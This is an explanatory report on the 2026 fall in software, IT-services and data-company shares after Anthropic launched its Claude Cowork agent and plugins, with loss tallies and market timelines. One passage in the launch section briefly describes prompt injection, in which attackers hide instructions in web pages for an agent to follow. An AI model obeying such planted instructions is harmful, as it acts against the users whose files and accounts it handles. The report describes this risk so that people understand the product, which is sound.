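# The 2026 software stock selloff after the launch of Claude Cowork

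## What is Claude Cowork, and how do software companies make money?

On 12 January 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, and investors began to sell shares in companies that rent software to businesses. An agent uses files and programs to carry out a task over many steps, instead of only answering questions. The selling grew in February, after Anthropic gave Cowork add-ons for legal, financial and sales work, and an index of large US software companies lost more than 26% between late January and its low point in April. The index then recovered, and on 6 October it stood at its highest level since November 2025, Jose (2026) reported for Reuters in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. Some of the best-known companies remained far below their prices at the start of the year. Salesforce, which sells software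 for managing customers, was still down nearly 28% for the year on 4 December, according to *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year* (Jadeja, 2026).

### What Cowork did at launch

Cowork is a section of the desktop app for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The user picks a folder on their computer and gives Claude access to it. Claude can then read, edit and create files there, but it cannot access anything the user has not shared with it. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), users can also link Claude to outside services through "connectors" and let it work in a web browser through a companion product, Claude in Chrome.

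Few people could use Cowork at first. Anthropic released it only for Apple computers, as a "research preview", an early version meant to show the company what people would do with it. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) noted that it was open only to subscribers on the Max plans, at $100 or $200 a month. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got it on 16 January, and the Team and Enterprise plans, which organisations buy, on 23 January. A Windows version followed on 10 February. *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (Semafor, 2026) reported falling software shares on 18 January, when Cowork was six days old. Investors were reacting to what such a tool might become, since hardly any company could yet have put it to work.

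Before Cowork, Anthropic already sold Claude Code, an agent for programmers that runs in a terminal, the text window where they type commands. Customers also used it for other tasks. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that people researched vacations and built slide decks with it. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. An agent that can run code and type terminal commands is useful for almost any computer task, but most office workers don't know how to use a terminal. Cowork kept the foundations of Claude Code and replaced the terminal with a panel in an ordinary app. Anthropic said that AI did most of the work of developing Cowork, The Decoder reported in *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022*.

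*Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's own examples, filling out an expense report from a folder of receipt photos. An employee back from a business trip might have thirty such photos. With an ordinary chatbot, the employee uploads them, asks for a table, copies the reply into a spreadsheet and repairs the columns. With Cowork, the employee opens the app, clicks "Cowork" in the sidebar, selects the folder and asks in plain language for a spreadsheet with the date, merchant and amount of each expense, plus the total. Claude writes a plan, reads the figures from the images and saves the finished spreadsheet in the folder, reporting its progress as it goes. While Claude works, the employee can add instructions, such as giving hotel bills their own column. They can also queue a second job, such as drafting the trip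 report from scattered notes, and Claude will work on both in parallel.

Somebody still has to check Claude's work, because a total based on a misread receipt looks as tidy as a correct one. Anthropic warned that Claude can delete files if a user tells it to and that it may misunderstand instructions, so the company had it ask before taking any significant action. Anthropic also warned of "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. The company had built defences, but it described agent safety as a problem the whole industry was still working on.

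### What the plugins added

Cowork launched as a general-purpose tool. On 30 January Anthropic released 11 plugins, packages that prepare Cowork for a particular kind of work. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists ten fields: personal productivity, search across a company's documents, sales, finance, data analysis, legal work, marketing, customer support, product management and biology research. The eleventh plugin helps users write their own. All paying Claude users could install them, and Anthropic published the files openly, so anyone could read or change them.

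A plugin is a folder of text files, mostly written in prose. In its guide to the collection, *Knowledge Work Plugins*, Anthropic promises "no code, no infrastructure, no build steps". Some of the files are "skills", written guidance on how to do a job well, which Claude consults when the subject comes up. Others define commands, which are shortcuts the user types to start a set procedure. A settings file lists the connections to other programs, which run through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to software. A plugin can also include sub-agents, which handle parts of a task for Claude. Anthropic's example was a sales plugin that links Claude to a company's customer database, includes guidance on how the company sells, and offers commands for tasks ranging from researching a prospect to following up a call.

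The legal plugin drew the most attention, though its components were modest. Anthropic's guide, *Legal Productivity Plugin*, lists five commands and six skills for in-house lawyers. One command reviews a contract. Another sorts incoming non-disclosure agreements (contracts to keep information secret) into green (approve), yellow (a lawyer should look at certain points) and red (full review). The other three look up existing agreements with a supplier, write briefings, and draft replies to routine inquiries.

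Claude reviews contracts against a "playbook", a text file in which the legal department writes down what it will accept. In the sample playbook, the standard position on liability is that neither side can owe the other more than 12 months of fees. Anything from 6 to 24 months is acceptable, and a contract with unlimited liability must go to a senior lawyer. To review a supplier's draft, the user uploads it, types the command and explains which side the company is on and when it needs to sign. Claude then checks each clause. If the draft limits liability to three months of fees, Claude marks the limit as outside the range and proposes replacement wording. If connected to them, Claude can also fetch documents from storage services such as Box, or read messages in Slack, a workplace chat program.

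The guide states that the plugin does not provide legal advice, and Anthropic's web page for the plugin, *Legal*, told users to have licensed attorneys review everything it produced. The sample positions reflect US law, so a company in London or Sydney had to rewrite them. The plugin also came without a library of case law. Fortune (2026) published a piece by a developer of legal AI at Thomson Reuters, which sells such a library, about a company lawyer who tested Claude on a contract and found that it had drawn on Wikipedia. The writer concluded that a model without authoritative sources will use whatever it can find, which is a fair point despite the writer's obvious interest in making it.

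Lawyers and legal managers who looked at the plugin were mostly unexcited about the engineering. Damien Behan, of the law firm Brodies, told Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, that it was "effectively a set of prompts" that would work with any language model. What Behan did find different was that Cowork could read the firm's own files. Michael Kennedy, of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, said that "technically, none of this is new", and put the market's reaction down to the polish, the Anthropic name and the fact that anyone could try it. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026), Sheena Ferrari, who had run legal operations at several technology companies, expected to have to hire somebody to set it up, and thought that specialist vendors had more and better connections to other programs. Jenn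 McCarron, who had done the same job at Netflix, was more impressed. McCarron said that few of the largest US companies were actually using software to sort non-disclosure agreements, though vendors already sold it. But Cowork made individual employees faster, in McCarron's view, and was no substitute for a system that serves a whole department. (Bloomberg Law, a sister service, sells competing tools, as the article discloses.)

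Anthropic filled some of the gaps within months. On 24 February it announced connections between Cowork and the products of several companies whose shares had fallen, including Salesforce, the accounting-software maker Intuit and the electronic-signature company Docusign. In May it added 12 more legal plugins and over 20 connectors to software that lawyers use, according to *Claude per il settore legale* (2026). By then legal professionals had become the most engaged Cowork users of any office profession.

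### Seats, renewals and records

That sales plugin connects to a company's customer database, which is often a Salesforce product that the company pays for by subscription. This is software as a service, or SaaS. Companies once bought a copy of a program and installed it on their own machines. A SaaS vendor instead runs the program on its own servers, and the company pays for as long as its staff use it over the internet.

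Software companies usually charge by the seat, meaning the customer pays a fee for each named user. If a seat costs $100 a month, a company that buys seats for 1,000 salespeople pays $1.2 million a year. The vendor earns more when the customer hires more people, buys another product for the same people, or pays a higher price. It earns less when the customer needs fewer users, so vendors worry about an agent that does the work of some of them.

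Contracts commonly run for a year or longer, and most customers renew. If 95% of customers renew each year, about 60% are still paying after ten years, compared with about 11% if 80% renew. A vendor with high renewals begins each year with much of its revenue already under contract. Companies publish the contracted revenue they expect to book over the next 12 months, and analysts can predict this figure closely. *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (MarketWatch, 2026) quoted an analyst who thought investors would welcome a figure from Okta, a security-software company, that was just 2% above expectations, a difference that would be minor in many industries.

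High margins also attract investors. Writing the program is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little beyond computing and support, and established SaaS companies often keep more than 70 cents of each dollar of revenue after those costs. Much of what they keep then goes to programmers and salespeople, whose pay does not shrink when a customer leaves. A vendor with $100 of revenue might spend $25 on running the service and $55 on staff, leaving a profit of $20. If it loses a tenth of its revenue, it saves only $2.50 in running costs, and its profit drops to $12.50, a fall of more than a third. Revenue growth likewise raises profit by a larger percentage, and SaaS investors got that growth for most of two decades.

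Investors commonly compare a share's price with the company's expected profit per share over the next 12 months. For a basket of SaaS shares put together by the bank Morgan Stanley, that ratio averaged more than 55 over the ten years to January 2026, according to The Decoder. At 55 times profit, a buyer would need 55 years to earn the money back if profits stayed flat, so the price made sense only to someone who expected profits to grow for a long time and saw little risk of being wrong. The average is somewhat inflated because many SaaS companies spent nearly all their revenue on winning customers, and a tiny profit makes the ratio very large. Even so, the ratio had fallen steeply by mid-January 2026, to 18, the lowest on record.

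Customers renew partly out of habit. Their staff know the software and are reluctant to learn another vendor's screens and procedures, which *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls "lock-in". Some products are even harder to replace because they are systems of record, the programs that hold a company's authoritative data. An employee's salary may appear in emails, budgets and spreadsheets, but if they disagree, the company pays wages and tax on the figure in the payroll system. Replacing that system means moving years of records without an error, deciding again who may see what, and reconnecting every other program that draws on it. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, made a similar point about large companies in general to Zahn (2026), in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*. He said that thousands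 of employees have built their routines around existing products, which companies can't instantly swap for an AI model.

The employee gets the money back once the figures from Cowork's spreadsheet of receipts are in the company's accounting program. That program, not the spreadsheet, is the system of record. Cowork may well replace some of the typing, but it doesn't replace the accounting program.

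### What the US software index contains

News reports usually measured the selloff with a share index, a single number that tracks the combined price of a group of shares. Reuters followed the S&P 500 software and services index ("the US software index" from here on), which covers the software companies among roughly 500 of the largest companies listed in the United States. The index weights each company in proportion to its stock market value. If one company makes up half of such an index and gains 10% while every other member loses 10%, the index does not move.

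This matters because Microsoft is by far the largest member. It sells software by the seat, but it also rents out computing power, and demand for AI increases that business. In late July Microsoft reported its fastest growth in cloud computing for four years and had its best day on the stock market since October 2008, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社, in *美股软件板块也将迎来“业绩大考” 夏季狂飙能否延续?* (2026). The software sector of the S&P 500 rose 24% over about a month to late August, while IGV, a widely traded fund that spreads its money more evenly across software companies, rose 18% from its July low. Microsoft's weight in the sector probably explains a good part of the difference.

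Other members are no closer to the SaaS model. Oracle, like Microsoft, rents out computing power as well as selling business software. Jose counts Accenture as part of the sector, but it is a consultancy, which sells its staff's time. Makers of security software do sell subscriptions, but AI has helped them. By October, the shares of Crowdstrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all at least doubled in 2026, as companies spent more on protecting themselves. Two of the companies most exposed to the legal plugin are not in the index: Thomson Reuters, based in Toronto, and RELX, the London-based owner of the legal database LexisNexis.

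So the index could be up 5% for the year in early October while a typical seller of seats was doing much worse. ServiceNow, whose software handles requests to a company's IT and other support departments, was down 42.8% for the year by 20 November, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026). Part of that loss came after the October high, when its shares fell 19% on a cautious forecast. Valuations differ too. *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网, put the US software index's ten-year average at 26.3 times profits, less than half the figure for Morgan Stanley's SaaS basket. On 8 October the index stood at 25.4, almost back to its own average.

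## What happened to software shares during 2026?

Software shares fell from the middle of January until 10 April. They rebounded until the start of June, dropped again for three weeks, and then climbed to a high in October before a wider fall in AI shares pulled them down again. The size of the April losses depends on which companies are counted. On 9 April the US software index was down 25.5% for the year, according to Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026) reported that on the same day the IGV fund was down more than 27% and an index of SaaS companies almost 40%. To return to its level at the start of the year, the US software index needed to gain 34%, and the SaaS index almost 67%.

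### The launch week

Cowork came out on Monday 12 January. By that Friday, Intuit had lost 16% in its worst week since 2022, and Salesforce and Adobe had each lost more than 11%. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reported that SaaS shares were down 15% for the year. That figure is for Morgan Stanley's basket of SaaS shares, which had already fallen 11% in 2025, according to The Decoder.

The 15% fall is measured from 1 January, so it includes six trading days before Anthropic announced Cowork. The software fund IGV fell 6.4% in the launch week and was down 7% for the month (Asianet Newsable, 2026), so it had lost less than 1% before the launch. The narrower SaaS basket may have followed a different path, and the timing alone can't prove that Cowork caused the losses.

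Jordan Klein, a technology specialist at the Japanese bank Mizuho, told clients that many fund managers saw "no reasons to own software no matter how cheap" it got. ServiceNow traded at its lowest price in years, even though the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, was close to a record high.

Intuit's 16% fall is hard to reconcile with some later accounts, which leave this week out. For example, techntrek's *The $2 Trillion Selloff*, a timeline on a technology blog, claims that the market "barely noticed" the launch and that Wall Street paid attention only after the plugins came out.

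### The results of 29 January

The next big fall came on Thursday 29 January, before Anthropic had released any plugins, when investors reacted to new results from Microsoft, ServiceNow and the German company SAP. The US software index dropped 8.7% during the day, to its lowest level in nine months, according to Reuters' *US software stocks slump as AI disruption fears take over* (2026).

SAP and Microsoft had given investors ordinary reasons to sell. SAP forecast weaker cloud business than analysts had expected, and its shares fell about 15%. Microsoft reported slower cloud growth and record spending on AI, and its market value fell by $357 billion in a single day (Bloomberg, 2026). ServiceNow's shares fell 10% even though it beat expectations for the quarter and forecast more subscription revenue than analysts had predicted. Morgan Stanley analysts called its report "good, but not good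 enough", according to CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear*.

Shares of companies that had not yet reported their own results also fell. Salesforce was down 7.1% during the day, Intuit 7.8%, and HubSpot, which sells marketing software, 11.5%. Adam Turnquist, a strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, thought prices reflected a worst case in which "software is dead".

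IGV lost 5.4% on 29 January, noticeably less than the US software index, probably because of Microsoft's weight in the index. Part of the index's fall therefore reflected Microsoft shareholders' worries about the cost of AI and the growth of the company's cloud business, rather than fear that an agent would replace its software. Even so, IGV was by then about 22% below its recent high, past the 20% drop that traders call a bear market. It fell 15% in January, its worst month since 2008.

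### The plugins and the first week of February

Anthropic released the plugins the next day, Friday 30 January. Software shares slipped again on Monday, but the heavy selling began on Tuesday 3 February, after the plugins had been public for a weekend and a full trading day.

The selloff started in London. *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services* (Easton, Ren and Reinicke) reports that before American markets opened, London traders were pointing to a page on Anthropic's website to explain steep falls in the shares of RELX and two other companies that sell data. RELX lost 14% by the end of the day. According to CNN (2026), Thomson Reuters lost 15.83%, its largest one-day fall on record, and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services to individuals and small businesses, lost 19.68%. Thomson Reuters had already fallen for seven sessions in a row. Wolters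 Kluwer, a Dutch company that also supplies the legal profession, fell too.

General software companies fell less. The US software index lost nearly 4% on the day and IGV lost 4.6%, while Goldman Sachs's basket of American software shares lost 6% in its worst day since the tariff announcements of April 2025. Asset managers and financial data providers also fell sharply.

Two of the hardest-hit companies, Thomson Reuters and RELX, own the kind of legal library that Anthropic's legal plugin lacked. Investors seem to have reacted more to Anthropic's direction than to the product itself. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) quoted the KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader as saying, "While today it’s legal tech, tomorrow it might be sales or marketing or finance." The same release already included plugins for sales, marketing and finance.

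Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the share-trading desk of the investment bank Jefferies, said of the selloff to Bloomberg, "We call it the 'SaaSpocalypse'". *Software 'SaaSpocalypse'* (Mishra, 2026) repeated the remark early on 4 February. Favuzza also described the trading as "get me out" selling, by holders who cared little about the price. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* credits Favuzza with inventing the word "SaaSpocalypse", though the "we" may mean that the whole desk was already using it. Reuters used "software-mageddon" on 5 February but was also using "SaaSpocalypse" by October.

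On Wednesday the US software index slipped another 0.73%, its sixth loss in a row. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reported after the close that the index was nearly 13% lower than six sessions earlier and 26% below its October 2025 peak. Thomson Reuters closed up almost 2% and LegalZoom more than 1%, while RELX lost a further 1.3%. Earlier that day, while the markets were still open, Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) had reported Thomson Reuters down about 2%, RELX down about 4% and Wolters Kluwer down 1.8%.

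Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Thursday 5 February. The US software index fell 4.6% that day, more than it had on Tuesday. ServiceNow lost 7.6%, Microsoft 5% and Salesforce 4.7%, Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters. Thomson Reuters lost another 5.6%, although it had just raised its dividend and published results close to expectations. The European legal publishers rose, RELX by 2.9% and Wolters Kluwer by 2%. By the close, the software index was about 21% below its average over the previous 200 trading days, the widest gap since June 2022.

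Hedge funds had been getting out of software for some time. By 3 February, their net holdings of software shares (the shares they owned minus their bets on falling prices) had fallen to less than 3% of their exposure, a record low, from 18% in 2023, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Bloomberg. The data company Ortex told Singh and Ahmed that bets against larger software companies had been growing for three months. Buyers who usually step in after a sharp drop mostly stayed away until Friday. "Stocks go down enough then that creates negative momentum, and then other people sell", Gil Luria of the brokerage D.A. Davidson told Ford and Reinicke.

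On Friday 6 February, IGV regained part of the 12% it had lost over the previous four days. The US software index lost about 8% over the week, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. Thomson Reuters' shares in Canada fell 20%, their steepest weekly fall ever. HubSpot, Zscaler (a security company) and Atlassian (an Australian maker of project-planning software) each lost more than 16%.

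Share prices in general did not fall. The S&P 500 had set a record high earlier that week. From the start of the year to 6 February, the broad American market was flat, while a wider index of North American software companies fell more than 20% (Struta, 2026).

### Which loss figure is right?

Reported losses from the selloff range from $285 billion to $2 trillion. Most of these figures are sound, but they cover different companies and periods, and later articles often mix them up.

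Software, financial-services and asset-management stocks lost a combined $285 billion on Tuesday 3 February alone. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* gives that figure as the loss for the US software index. StockStory's *Amplitude, Atlassian, and Guidewire Software Stocks Trade Down* (2026) describes it in one place as the loss from a single session and in another as the loss over 48 hours. Bloomberg calculated that 164 stocks in the same three sectors lost $611 billion over the whole week.

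Reuters counted only the members of the US software index, but started from 28 January. On that basis, the loss was about $830 billion by Wednesday 4 February and about $1 trillion a day later. That period includes the results of 29 January, when Microsoft alone lost $357 billion, or 43% of the $830 billion, before Anthropic had released the plugins. The index fell nearly 13% over the six sessions to 4 February, and Tuesday and Wednesday account for less than five points of that. About two thirds of the fall had therefore happened by Monday evening, so it is a mistake to attribute the full $830 billion to the plugins.

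Ford and Reinicke reported a second figure of almost $1 trillion over seven days for the companies that IGV holds. The two totals largely overlap because both include Microsoft and other big companies, so adding them would count those companies twice.

The $2 trillion figure has caused the most confusion because sources give different periods for the loss. *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the figure from strategists at the bank JPMorgan. They were describing a 34% fall over 12 months and counted the loss "from the peak". However, Edwards' introduction says the money disappeared "last week", and techntrek says it disappeared in eight trading sessions.

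Reuters' figures show that this can't be right. If a 13% fall erased $830 billion, the companies in the index were worth about $6.4 trillion before it and $5.6 trillion after it. The index was then 26% below its October peak, so the companies had been worth around $7.5 trillion at the peak. They had therefore lost about $1.9 trillion over the months since October, which is close to JPMorgan's figure.

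| Loss | Companies counted | Period | News report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | Tuesday 3 February | Easton and colleagues |
| $611 billion | 164 companies in the same three sectors | 2 to 6 February | Bloomberg |
| About $830 billion | US software index | 28 January to 4 February | Reuters |
| Almost $1 trillion | Companies held by IGV | Seven days, reported on 5 February | Ford and Reinicke |
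| About $1 trillion | US software index | 28 January to 5 February | Singh and Ahmed |
| About $2 trillion | Software companies in the S&P 500 | From the peak to early February | Edwards, quoting JPMorgan |

The $285 billion figure is the best of these measures of the immediate reaction to the plugins, though part of it comes from companies that don't make software. The $611 billion figure also includes the reaction to Claude Opus 4.6 and anything else that moved prices that week.

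### From February to the April low

The rebound of 6 February continued into the following Monday and then faded. On 20 February Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in software and suggests fixes, and investors sold shares in security-software companies. By 23 February the US software index was 25% below its level on the day Cowork came out, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. SaaS shares jumped on 24 February, when Anthropic announced integrations with other companies' products, but recovered only part of their losses.

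Most of the index's fall came in the six weeks after the launch, when it lost 25%. On 9 April, more than six weeks later, it was down 25.5% for the year. The first figure is measured from the launch and the second from the start of the year, but if the index moved roughly as IGV did in the first days of January, it stood at about the same level on both dates. The first quarter was the worst for software shares since 2008, according to Barchart's *Software Stocks Just Had Their Worst Quarter Since 2008*.

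The last drop came in the second week of April. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in existing software that the company allowed only about 40 large technology businesses to use it. Hopes for a ceasefire between the United States and Iran lifted share prices, including those of software companies, on Wednesday 8 April. On Thursday the ceasefire looked uncertain and worries about AI returned. The US software index fell 2.6%, and IGV fell 3.9% to its lowest close since November 2023. The SaaS index fell 4.8%, bringing its loss for the week to 9%.

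This time security companies were among the main losers. CrowdStrike, Okta, Cloudflare and SentinelOne fell between 4.9% and 6.5%, and Zscaler fell 8.8%, though a broker had also withdrawn its recommendation to buy Zscaler that day. Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit, Atlassian and the HR software company Workday fell between 3.7% and 6.8%. Investors had worried about seats in January, and now they also had the weakness of existing software to consider, which Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told Reuters Mythos had shown along with how fast AI was improving.

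IGV reached its low on Friday 10 April, more than a third below its September 2025 peak. The fall of more than 26% that Jose reported for the US software index is measured only from late January, so it leaves out Cowork's launch week and probably includes 29 January, when Microsoft's shares fell sharply. It is a reasonable measure of the whole slump, but the period it covers does not match either of Anthropic's two releases.

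### A rebound, a relapse and the October high

The fund had its best week in 25 years almost immediately, according to a MarketWatch summary of 18 April in Options Analysis Suite's *IGV Latest News* (2026). It then rose 21% in May, its best month since October 2001. By 2 June it was at least 40% above its low and, for the first time, higher than at the start of the year. The May and June figures come from StockStory, a site that recommends shares. StockStory attributed the final stretch of the rise to individual investors and options traders, and argued that most fund managers who had sold in the winter failed to buy back in time.

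Most of that gain soon disappeared. Software shares fell for two days at the start of June, and Atlassian lost 7% on the second day. On 9 June Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Workday, Oracle and the data-analysis company Palantir lost around 3% that day, according to ERP Today, and Atlassian lost 2.9%. On the same day the US military confirmed that one of its helicopters had gone down near Oman, and President Trump blamed an Iranian attack. StockStory argued that this news also hurt software shares, because a conflict in the Gulf could keep interest rates high, and high rates reduce what investors will pay now for profits years away. It is therefore uncertain how much of the day's fall the new models caused.

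By 23 June IGV was down 17.4% for the year, while an S&P 500 fund was up 9.5%, according to Trefis' *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)* (2026). Three weeks earlier IGV had been level for the year, so it had lost more than half of its rebound. A dip of about 3% on 9 June was only a small part of that fall. Because of this relapse, Jose dates the recovery from late June, although the low was in April.

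The second recovery lasted longer. Microsoft's results in late July boosted it, and from July to September the US software index had its best quarter since the second quarter of 2020. During that quarter, companies in the index reported good results and announced partnerships with AI companies.

One interruption to the recovery came on 17 August, when Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue had passed $11.5 billion. That afternoon ServiceNow fell 4.5% and monday.com, which sells project management software, fell 4.9%, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic二季收入超115亿 软件股集体大跌* (2026). Unlike the winter's product launches, the revenue was a sign that customers were spending large sums on AI tools, possibly from their software budgets. The sector was higher again by the end of the month. Shares in monday.com had missed the recovery and were down 42% for the year.

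On 6 October the US software index rose 1.3%, reaching the high that Jose reported, and was up 5% for the year. It had gained about 41% since 9 April. An index of chipmakers' shares was up 87.5% for the year. Turnquist, who had said in January that prices reflected the death of software, told Jose that AI had been "more of an enabler" than a disruptor for many software companies.

### The autumn fall

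Software shares were falling again on 16 October, ten days after the high, because investors had begun to question who would pay for all the data centres that AI companies planned to build. By midday IGV was down 4%, while a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 was down 1.35%. Moadel (2026) reported in *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread* that ServiceNow and Palantir had each lost 5% and Salesforce 4%. Investors had sold ServiceNow and Salesforce in February because AI might be good enough to replace their products, but Moadel argued that they sold in October because both companies had come to depend on the AI boom continuing.

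ServiceNow then fell 19%. The broad market was calmer by early December. The S&P 500 ended the week to 4 December at 7,297.07, less than half a point lower than a week before (Der Stieg, 2026, *Beneath the Index*). Industrial, communications and healthcare companies together added 35 points to the index that week, and the rest of the market subtracted slightly more. Salesforce was still down nearly 28% for the year, about the same as in the first days of February.

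## Which other industries and countries were hit?

During February 2026 investors sold shares in one industry after another because they thought AI might do the work of those industries. They started with IT services companies, most of them in Asia, and moved on to insurance brokers, wealth managers, property agents, freight brokers, security-software companies and IBM. Journalists could usually trace the selling to an announcement, but the product announced was often small and sometimes had different customers from the companies whose shares fell.

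### IT services in Asia and data companies in Europe

India's IT companies had some of the largest and longest-lasting losses. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and their rivals write and maintain software for businesses abroad, and they bill largely for their staff's hours. If a client pays for 100 programmers and AI agents let 70 do the same work, the client will want to pay for 70. Dugar, writing for Reuters, said this reliance on billable hours made the $315 billion industry look especially vulnerable.

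The Nifty IT, an index of ten Indian IT companies, fell 6.4% in the week to 6 February. Rediff's *Worst Week In 4 Months* (2026) linked the fall to Anthropic's recent announcements. The index lost another 8.2% the following week, and TCS, Infosys and Wipro were down 6% to 7% during trading on Thursday 12 February. As well as AI, Rediff's *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?* (2026) pointed to fading hopes of an early cut in US interest rates, which matters to companies with many American clients.

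Some analysts thought investors had gone too far. Piyush Pandey of Centrum Broking, quoted in The Financial Express' *AI fears wipe out $50b from Indian IT stocks in Feb* (2026), said that IT companies would remain relevant, "albeit with a leaner headcount". But companies that charge by the hour would earn less with fewer staff unless they changed their pricing. By 24 February the Nifty IT index was down 19% for the month, its worst monthly fall since September 2008, according to Angel One's *Nifty IT Index Crash* (2026).

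The index was still down about 21% for the year on 15 September. It jumped as much as 5.2% that day after AI executives called for slower development, so fear of AI was evidently still holding the shares down. Three weeks later the US software index was up for the year.

Japan's NEC, Fujitsu and Nomura Research build and run computer systems for other organisations, so they look exposed for much the same reason as the Indian companies. They fell 7% to 11% on 4 February and pulled down the Nikkei, Japan's main share index, according to a Reuters story carried by London South East, a British investment site. Of the big South Korean software companies in a list by Digital Today, a local technology news site, Hyundai AutoEver fell the most. It also builds systems for other companies. In the site's view, Korean software shares were starting to move in step with American technology shares.

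Europe has fewer large software companies, and its heaviest losses were among companies that sell information. London Stock Exchange Group, which earns much of its money from financial data, lost nearly 13% on 3 February, the day RELX and Wolters Kluwer also fell sharply. Advertising agencies fell too. According to a news report on the LexisNexis website, Omnicom of New York lost nearly 10% and the French agency Publicis lost more than 9%, though Publicis had also published results that day.

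| Market | Period | Falls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Week to 6 February | Infosys 8.2%, Tech Mahindra 7.1% | Rediff |
| Japan | 4 February | NEC, Nomura Research and Fujitsu, 7% to 11% | London South East |
| South Korea | Week to 6 February | Hyundai AutoEver 15.5%, Douzone Bizon 14%, Hancom 11%, AhnLab 7.7%, Samsung SDS 4.4% | Digital Today |
| Europe | 3 February | RELX 14%, London Stock Exchange Group 13%, Wolters Kluwer 12% | London South East |

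Asian software shares fell again on 24 February after losses in New York. In Hong Kong, the business software company Kingdee dropped nearly 10% during the morning and SenseTime lost around 6.5%, according to GMT8 Press' *AI panic emotion reappears, Asian software stocks fall* (2026). SenseTime is itself an AI company, so investors were not always careful about what they sold.

### Brokers, advisers and a former karaoke company

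On Monday 9 February the selling reached insurance brokers, who compare policies for their customers and advise them on what to buy. Willis Towers Watson lost 12%, its worst day since November 2008, and Arthur J. Gallagher and Aon each lost more than 9%. *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (Hughes, 2026) blamed an app from Insurify, an American insurance comparison website. A driver describes their car and driving record to ChatGPT, and the app finds them quotes.

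The explanation has some weaknesses. Insurify said it had launched the app on 3 February, six days earlier. In *The Latest AI Selloff*, Alpert blamed a different product, a home insurance app that the Spanish insurer Tuio announced on the Monday itself. Neither app does much of the work of Aon or Willis Towers Watson, which mainly arrange insurance for companies. Insurify's co-founder, Giorgos Zacharia, told Struta that the selloff was possibly an "overreaction", but predicted that many other brokers would release similar apps. Gallagher's shares kept falling and were down 17.9% for the week by Thursday's close.

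Wealth managers' shares fell next, on Tuesday 10 February, after the start-up Altruist added tax planning to Hazel, its AI assistant for financial advisers. Raymond James fell 8.85% and Charles Schwab 7.5%, according to TheStreet Pro's *Can Charles Schwab Recover After Hazel AI Tool Sparks Bloodbath?*, and LPL lost more than 7%. Altruist had made Hazel for advisers to use, but many reports took the falls as a sign that AI would replace them. *The Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2026), a newsletter for the profession, offered a better explanation, which most of the coverage had missed. Schwab, LPL and Raymond James hold clients' money on behalf of independent advisers, and Altruist competes with them for that business. An adviser who likes Hazel might move clients' accounts to Altruist, so on this view shareholders had a real reason to worry.

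Shares in property companies fell on 11 February without any clear trigger. CBRE and Cushman & Wakefield, which help companies find and manage offices, had their worst day since 2020. If AI reduces the number of office workers, companies will need less space, but CBRE's chief executive, Bob Sulentic, said this would take a long time.

Trucking and logistics shares fell a day later, after Algorhythm Holdings announced that its software let customers handle 300% to 400% more freight without hiring more staff. Algorhythm, which used to sell karaoke machines, had a stock market value of $6 million and had reported less than $2 million in sales for its latest quarter. An index of American trucking shares dropped 6.6%, and the freight broker CH Robinson lost 15%, after being down a record 24% earlier in the day. In Europe, Kuehne + Nagel fell 13% and DSV 11%. "Never in my wildest dreams would I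 ever have imagined a day like today", Algorhythm's chief executive, Gary Atkinson, said in SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’*.

A freight broker finds trucks for companies with goods to move and takes a cut of the price. Software that matches loads with trucks could make the broker unnecessary. Citigroup analyst Ariel Rosa doubted that Algorhythm would be the company to do it but thought it quite likely that somebody would eventually try. A shareholder who agreed could reasonably have sold some CH Robinson shares, but the risk was no greater on 12 February than the day before, and the announcement mostly drew investors' attention to something they had been ignoring.

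### Security software and IBM

Cybersecurity stocks fell after Anthropic released Claude Code Security on Friday 20 February. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each closed about 8% lower and Okta more than 9% lower, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall*. JFrog, which helps companies manage and secure the software they build, fell nearly 25%.

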